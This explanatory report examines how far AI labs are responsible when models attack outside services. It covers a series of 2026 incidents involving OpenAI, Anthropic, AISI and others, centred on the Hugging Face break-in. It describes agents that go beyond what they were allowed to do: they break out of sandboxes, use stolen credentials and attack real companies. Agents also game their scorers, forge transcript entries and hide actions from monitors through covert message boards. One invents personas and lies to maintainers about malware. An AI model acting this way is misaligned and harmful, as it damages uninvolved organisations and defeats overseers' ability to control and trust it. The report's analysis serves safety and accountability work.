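# Why AI labs may tolerate or cause attacks on outside services, and why that is a safety problem

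## What does it mean for a lab to allow or create an attack?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies test how well their models can hack, meaning break into computer systems without permission. The target should be a mock-up or a machine set aside for the test, but in several tests in 2026 the models went beyond such targets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. By early August, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had disclosed cases of their own. These incidents made it a practical question how far a lab is responsible for an attack that its models carried out without being asked.

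### Training, testing and cheating

Labs improve their models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a simple program) scores each attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task. The method's weakness is that many graders check only the result, not how the model got there.

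An evaluation uses similar tasks and graders to measure what a model can do or how it behaves, without changing the model. The lab or an outside tester may run it. In both training and evaluation, the model often works as an agent, which means it has a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and takes many steps without a person approving each one.

An agent's commands run on a real computer, so labs confine them to a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet or to other systems. The isolation varies in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no internet access but let agents install software through an internal service with an outside connection. In the tests behind AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately left the internet open so that agents could fetch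 tools as a human attacker would. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a configuration error had left the internet connection open when the testing contractor Irregular ran hacking exercises on OpenAI's models, although the models were told they had no internet access.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a call centre pays bonuses for good customer ratings, and a clerk sends the rating link only to callers who sounded pleased. The average rating rises, but the service doesn't improve. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested AI models in almost exactly this situation. Each model served one friendly and one hostile customer, with instructions to share the link at the end, and the researchers measured how much more often it left the link out for the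 hostile one. Every frontier model tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight set-ups of this kind. In four pairs of openly available models, compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw lowered the rate, but not to zero.

Most of those models date from 2025, but newer ones behave the same way. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found that every model examined tried to cheat in some of the institute's hacking tests. AISI counted any action outside the scope of the task or against its explicit rules as cheating. Examples included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI thinks the details of a lab's training matter a good deal.

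Cheating in an evaluation spoils a measurement, but cheating in training does more damage because a cheat that the grader misses becomes more likely next time. In one example from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the testing tool, reached the original and copied it. The grader rewarded the copy, so training reinforced the behaviour. Some weeks before the report, Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case on his weblog, suspected that training was the key to the attack. OpenAI's account partly supports this. The break-in happened during evaluations, but the model mainly responsible had been through training in which this kind of probing became more common.

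### Why labs test for hacking with safeguards off

Labs measure hacking ability to determine how much protection a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model at the "High" level must not go into use until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. A model is Critical for hacking if it can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was then preparing. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. If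 a test understated a model's ability, the lab would not take such precautions.

Many of these tests are based on capture-the-flag, a contest in which human hackers race to get past a defence and find a "flag", a secret string of characters. Models quickly became good at it. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest events, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human entrants. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November with a newer model.

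A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model so that testers can compare them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a particularly hard one, built from 898 cases of real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome-like browsers, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the flawed program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has to turn the flaw into an attack that runs commands the agent has no right to run. To succeed, it must find the flag, which is placed where only such an attack should reach, and a second AI agent must confirm from the record of the attempt that it used the flaw in question rather than a shortcut.

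With two hours per task, the best model in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those scores are already out of date, as Anthropic has since reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on the benchmark than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution. An agent that can't solve a task honestly but keeps trying has only dishonest methods left.

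Released models have safeguards (trained refusals and automatic filters) that stop them from helping with attacks. If these stayed on during a hacking test, a low score might mean only that the model had refused. Testers therefore switch them off, which Anthropic calls standard practice for such evaluations.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't justify leaving out all the safeguards that labs have sometimes left out. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when the agent strays does not stop it from solving the task as intended. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It estimates that the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring does require about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored, according to OpenAI's *Pacing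 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### From accident to staged attack

A third-party service is a system whose owner is neither the lab nor its contractor and never agreed to a test. When a model attacks one, the lab's role can fall anywhere on a four-step scale, which describes what the lab knew, did and wanted. The steps are not legal categories, since the law has its own tests of intent.

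| Step | The lab's position | Evidence that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable accident | It had no reason to expect the attack and took the care that the known risks called for | No earlier warning; a sandbox that had passed serious testing; a working monitor; a quick stop |
| Negligence | It did not see the danger, but a careful lab would have | Public reports of similar behaviour; usual or affordable precautions missing |
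| Tolerated attack | It did not order the attack, but had reason to expect it and did not take adequate steps to prevent or stop it | A specific warning that reached someone able to halt the work; work that continued or resumed with the danger still there |
| Staged attack | It intended the attack, for publicity or any other purpose | Instructions or a set-up that steered the model to the outside target; messages or plans from before the event |

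An invented case shows how the same break-in can count as any of the four. A lab gives a new model two hundred hacking puzzles on a Friday evening and lets it run until Monday. On Saturday night the model escapes the sandbox and breaks into a university library's server, where it expects to find the solutions.

Suppose the lab had paid specialists to attack the sandbox a month earlier, no model had ever tried to leave it, and this model got out through a software flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about. A monitor raises the alarm, and an engineer stops the run within an hour. This is an accident, and it is hard to name anything the lab should have done differently.

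If the lab had no monitor, the intrusion would continue until Monday morning. The lab would be negligent if other labs had already published accounts of models searching for answers on other people's machines, and its staff either hadn't read them or hadn't considered whether the same thing could happen in their own sandbox.

It becomes a tolerated attack if the head of testing let the run start after an engineer warned them on the Thursday that the model was already reaching the internet. The engineer had seen this in the logs of a smaller trial, but the head of testing needed results for a meeting on Tuesday. Nobody wished the library any harm. If the head of testing had closed the route and put someone on watch for the weekend, the case would be closer to negligence or even accident, depending on how good the repair was.

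An attack is staged only if a manager wanted the break-in. In this version, the manager picks the library, words the task so that the model will look there, leaves the connection open, and prepares a press release about the model's skill in advance. The library's losses may be no greater than in the other versions.

Real cases are harder to classify, partly because each published warning changes what counts as foreseeable. In June 2025, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the newest models were altering scoring code and getting hold of the answers used to check their work. A lab could still have argued then that such cheating would stay inside the test. That argument was much weaker after AISI's July 2026 study of cheating, in which a model given a task that was accidentally impossible ran code on an outside service to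 try to get into AISI's own systems.

AISI's own tests, which went wrong, began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities (2026)* describes critics who thought it was obvious by then that the models should not have had access to the open internet. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This fits negligence better than toleration, because the risk AISI had accepted was that of weaker models, although AISI had a warning from its own earlier test.

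According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's research systems on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, after a later outage and a round of repairs. Continuing work after a warning would be a sign of a tolerated attack. The repairs count against that reading, as does OpenAI's statement that the leaders handling the outage did not understand what the agents' communications with one another meant. But scattered knowledge can't be a full excuse, because it would give the worst-organised labs the best defence. A company that runs dangerous tests needs a way for warnings to reach the people who can stop them, and lacking one is itself a form of negligence.

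Proving intent requires a different kind of evidence. A lab may gain attention from an attack it never wanted, so the benefit shows at most that the lab had a motive. Even many lax precautions do not prove intent.

"Allowing" an attack and "creating" one are harder to separate here than in ordinary speech, because a lab that fails to contain a model has also trained it, set its task, given it a computer and switched off its refusals. The lab has therefore helped cause the attack, even if it did not order it. AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Some sceptics of the "rogue AI" label go further, arguing that evaluators should not be surprised when models hack real systems in pursuit of a goal that could well involve hacking them. If they are right, the tester contributed more to the attack and could more easily have foreseen it, so a case that looked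 like an accident may be negligence or toleration. Showing that the attack was intentional would still require evidence that someone at the lab wanted the outside system attacked.

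## What happened between OpenAI's models and Hugging Face?

The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. It is the best documented of that year's attacks because three parties published accounts of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible, and a detailed timeline followed on 27 July. OpenAI described the case on 5 August at Black Hat, a computer security conference, and in a technical report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the findings of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. All three accounts give times in UTC.

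### Messages in the package store

OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes and had no approved way to contact one another. But they all installed software through OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, and they shared one login to it.

That login also let them leave files in the package store. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but wrote a file to the store in the process. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board.

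By 26 May agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what others had posted. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and going online without permission. This is the earliest warning in OpenAI's account. OpenAI does not say there what the team did about it, and agents kept using both the board and the connection in June. If anyone with the power to stop the training heard of this, that would move the case from negligence towards toleration.

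OpenAI continued training anyway. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used the video of the Black Hat talk to compile a chronology, in which OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" research model on 11 June with access to the same Artifactory. This model later did most of the hacking. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* dates the model's testing from 7 May, but that seems to be the start of an earlier training run that the talk also covered. If Willison's dates are right, OpenAI exposed a new model to the board about two weeks after one of its teams saw the board in use.

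On May 26, more than six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents in an unrelated project used logins to strangers' Hugging Face accounts that they had found exposed online, and built a relay on the platform that let them visit other websites. OpenAI has found no connection between the two incidents.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory through another flaw. The second warning was the security alert a day later. On-call staff let the run continue even though responders had traced the activity to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and as a way into the rest of the network. On 29 June the agents ran their first programs on Artifactory, and they kept that control until their own traffic brought the service down late on 4 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would have interrupted this activity.

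### The outage and the restart

OpenAI took the outage, its third warning, much more seriously than the first two. On 5 July responders found accounts and programs that the agents had installed, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy came online early on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the routes it knew about and told JFrog about the flaw.

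Starting afresh also wiped the message board, although OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know it existed. Responders had worked out on 27 June, eight days earlier, that there was a board, but the leaders either had not heard this or had not taken it in.

OpenAI had fixed particular flaws, and Axios reported that it believed the problem was fixed, but the conditions behind the events of May and June remained. The test still contained tasks that may have no solution, the agents still shared one package store, and no monitor read their reasoning. The persistent research model had also been through training while the board and the internet connection worked, and deleting the messages could not undo that. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had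 risen sharply as training went on.

On 6 July, the day before hacking tests resumed, agents tried three times to get out through the rebuilt Artifactory and failed. One of them reached a public website at 00:06 on 8 July, after the rebuilt system had held for just under 47 hours.

### Why the agents turned to Hugging Face

The new round of tests involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, without its hacking filters.

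Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started what became the main message board. The flaw it had to exploit affected only output that the target program threw away, so it could never lead to the flag. The agent asked for ideas, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within the first hour, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generates its flags, and another later confirmed the method. From then on, agents could calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Their written reasoning shows that they held back from submitting these flags because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents tried to get past this check, but OpenAI had run the test without it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated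 flags.

The agents therefore looked for ways to make a calculated flag look honestly earned. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify the record of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to learn something for the others. For instance, one left behind a program that reported to the board after the agent had submitted its work, which revealed part of the command that starts the scorer.

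The agents included Hugging Face in their plan because it might have records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. The coordinator also sent agents to check whether the company's servers were connected to the test's target programs, but they found no sign of this.

According to METR and Redwood, the agents could already produce the test's answers and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes this as a correction to the first public explanation. OpenAI had announced on 21 July that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, and press coverage largely repeated that explanation.

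There is good but not overwhelming evidence that the main purpose of the break-in was to hide a cheat the agents had already found. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have several motives, and the model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When it chose one main motive per agent, about 60% fell under the scorer and about 30% under solutions and records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail. Stealing answers was thus a real but secondary aim for many agents, and OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers.

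Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not give the exact prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This counts against the idea that OpenAI steered its models towards Hugging Face. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and one declined to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

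### The attack

On 9 July, two agents broke out of their sandboxes into the underlying machines, and one of them then reached the internet through Artifactory. Other agents took over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a more convenient base for work outside OpenAI's network. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

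The attack grew quickly on 11 July. Before dawn, the agent that had found the logins uploaded a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server expose internal files, including credentials. Another agent did the same and published instructions on the board, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. Just after four in the afternoon, an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part.

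Less than 13 hours after gaining that first foothold, the agents had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. In all, they ran code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and took data from private datasets. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, its internal network and its messaging platform. On 13 July an agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the code, but nobody merged it and it never reached the live service.

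By then the attack was already fading. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the inquiry had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably shut them down. The shutdown is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

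Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's reconstruction, the first action took place at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions, most of them within a single day.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to users. It had reported the breach to law enforcement. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards. Commercial models had refused to help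 analyse the attack logs because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Hugging Face's notice should arguably have been a fourth warning. It described agents, apparently built on security research software, that worked from many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI ran broadly similar hacking tests, and less than two weeks earlier it had caught its own agents taking over an internal server. Hugging Face's guesses did not point to OpenAI, and the resemblance is much easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI could have checked its own test logs with little effort.

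OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face through an alarm about activity on its own systems. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity around Artifactory. Agents had regained administrator control there, some of them with material that earlier agents had left behind, and were moving through OpenAI's research systems. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the company might have taken considerably longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

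On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in at the company. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI concluded only after this that its models were probably responsible, a week after the last attack and eight weeks after its own team had seen an agent go online without permission.

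OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, but the announcement left out how the company learned of the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI also called the main model "pre-release", then explained a week later that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It had stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July.

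### What the numbers rest on

Most of the figures in circulation come from Wijk and colleagues, who worked from a copy of the message board and from transcripts, the step-by-step records of each agent's reasoning and actions. The figure on hard tasks comes from OpenAI.

| Figure | How the investigators or OpenAI obtained it | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents on the board | A search for transcripts that mention the main board's address | Leaves out agents that used only smaller boards |
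| About 700 agents in the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts and labelled those that attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped | Includes agents that only looked for logins or took part briefly |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Sorting rules applied to 1.2 million board entries, which yielded about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus an allowance for unsorted entries | Agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so the raw count means little |
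| About 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI first supplied about 285 that showed signs of the intrusion, then 1,196 from the search for the board's address; the two sets overlap | AI did most of the reading |
| 93% of the tasks discussed on the board | OpenAI compared these tasks with the 198 out of 898 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved | The outside inquiry did not check OpenAI's report |

The last figure implies that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because their tasks were hopeless, but part of the effect may be due to time, since agents that can't solve their task keep searching after others have finished. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when it allowed them more reasoning, and in some runs it allowed far more than its products do.

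The transcripts cover the attack well. When the investigators checked 100 randomly chosen messages, their set included the agents that had sent 99 of them. The first batch of 285 transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators got the fuller set only because they pointed out the gap and OpenAI invited them back.

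The investigators had only six days on site, and many transcripts run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them and checked selected passages themselves. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose. Hugging Face's own logs independently support the main facts of the break-in, but the findings about the agents' motives and how well they cooperated depend heavily on the model's work.

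The transcripts themselves may also be unreliable. Agents had developed ways to make the record show false commands or results, and the investigators found forged entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, and neither report makes clear whether they are.

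OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about $400,000 worth of free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the inquiry. It had the right to remove any information that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues could say whether they considered a cut important, and they report no important cuts beyond those they mark in the text. One marked cut concerns how the main model was trained and used. They also could not question that model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. In a footnote, they admit that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

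The most serious limit is that OpenAI restricted the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they saw only one transcript from before the clean-up of 6 July. The events of May, the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response were all outside their remit. The evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack, and what they did about it, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent embarrassing details such as the team that saw the board in May and the decision of 27 June. But OpenAI does not say in its report who received these warnings or why the work continued. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

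## Which other outside services were affected, and how did the cases differ?

Hugging Face was the best known of many targets. During the summer and autumn of 2026, cases came to light involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The affected services ranged from a security company to a wiki that hardly anyone had edited for ten years. The cases differ most in why the agents were online. Sometimes a contractor's test had an internet connection that the lab didn't know about. The UK's AISI wanted its agents online to make a hacking test realistic. In many other cases, there was no hacking test and the agents were looking things up on the web.

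### Contractor tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three break-ins by 24 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises with the testing contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

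In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target but found a real company of the same name online. It broke in, took credentials and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account did not mention deletions.

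Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, because it expected its fictional target to install it. The model spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's automatic checks removed the software after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which Claude used to enter that company's live database.

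An internal research model carried out the third break-in. It scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, then stopped on its own after identifying the system as real. By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic first found these incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but that search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as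 severe.

Six of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, but the share may be much higher among runs in which Claude actually obtained internet access. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because Claude could have obtained access in them, and its July account does not include the number in which it did.

Other labs had also used the contractor, Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. Neither lab names the site its model attacked, but the Opus 4.7 case is so similar that the two models may have been working on the same exercise, and may even have attacked the same site.

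OpenAI published its account on 4 August. A day later, Meta confirmed a report by the technology news site The Information that its Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability at another company. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May.

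Irregular stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. That is hardly reassuring, since it means the models needed no special skill to reach outside services. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who calls keeping models offline during such tests a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them.

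"Misconfiguration" may not be the right word. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic mentions both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its contractor, and says neither side knew the machines were online.

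If the source is right, Irregular opened the connection on purpose while Anthropic was telling its models that none existed. The two companies would then have run hacking tests for months without checking the most important precaution with each other. A wrong setting would be a more ordinary mistake, but the earliest known break-in was in January and Anthropic did not discover the problem until late July. Both versions look like negligence, because it is easy to check whether a sandbox is online. Neither includes an ignored warning that would suggest the break-ins were tolerated.

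### A hacking test with the internet open on purpose

AISI had chosen to put its agents online, so no such confusion arose there. From 25 to 28 July, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It later identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a public open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise and proposed a change that contained malicious code. To get the change accepted, it invented several people, one of whom publicly vouched for the code, and sent deceptive messages to the project's real maintainers. When someone said the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.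 A maintainer rejected the change.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert. A wary member of the public ran the code, but only in an isolated environment. Willison says this briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

The agents also used what other agents had left behind, as they had in OpenAI's package store, although no one had set up this cooperation. One left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view.

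AISI's instructions contributed to the problem. They listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but not what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had everything they needed.

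Going by the numbers, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These figures are not reliable as general rates, because the tasks were unusually hard, some were faulty, and agents that reused one another's accounts were not independent. Still, they suggest that such behaviour can be fairly common when a persistent model has a hacking task, an open connection and no clear rules about using that connection. Anthropic's much lower figure is hard to compare with these because it counts only successful break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet.

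AISI caught the problem itself. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. That was much faster than OpenAI's response to its own alarm on 19 July. But AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the behaviour began, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

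### Research tasks on the live web

The agents that took over DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, were doing web research rather than taking a hacking test. OpenAI had given them internet access for that research. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* adds that they were not supposed to post anything.

DseWiki, which anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Starting in May, agents used it for about two months to exchange advice on cheating in their tasks and hiding their actions from human monitors. Published counts of their contributions range from just over 15,000 to about 17,000. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

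The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident a day later. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, and one agent then set up a backup page and told the others where to find it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers take this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down.

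Other people then looked for similar traces. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes what they found. A chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher had received close to 30 edits, and agents working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites. Other agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to query the FBI's crime statistics.

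The FBI makes those statistics public. The researchers say the agents got around limits on automated use but did not hack a private database, so it is fair not to call this a break-in. But the agents used other people's keys, and the attack on Hugging Face also began with logins that someone had left in public.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also checked its own sites and reported the results in early October. Willison quotes the foundation's statement, which lists unauthorised edits, unsuccessful attempts to exploit a public note-taking tool and heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a database service. Most of this used up the foundation's computing power and created clean-up work, without causing data loss. Willison's best guess is that the same agents as on the German wiki, or a similar group, were responsible. The edits on Wikipedia's practice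 pages began on 12 May, a day after the first test edits that the Nightingale researchers had found.

Three of the four people who wrote the DseWiki report also accused OpenAI's agents of an undisclosed attack on RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby software. They published the accusation in September and date the attack to May. Many programmers rely on RubyGems, as Python programmers rely on PyPI, to deliver software that is safe to install.

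The clearest intrusion during ordinary research took place in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to that portal, and the agents dealt only with public information on several other Australian government sites. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, goes further and reports that the agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, and that Australia is conducting a forensic investigation.

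In October an OpenAI executive answered questions in Australia's parliament about the breach. He said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model uses the internet in forbidden ways. Apparently OpenAI could not do this reliably in June, although it had already sent large numbers of agents onto the live web.

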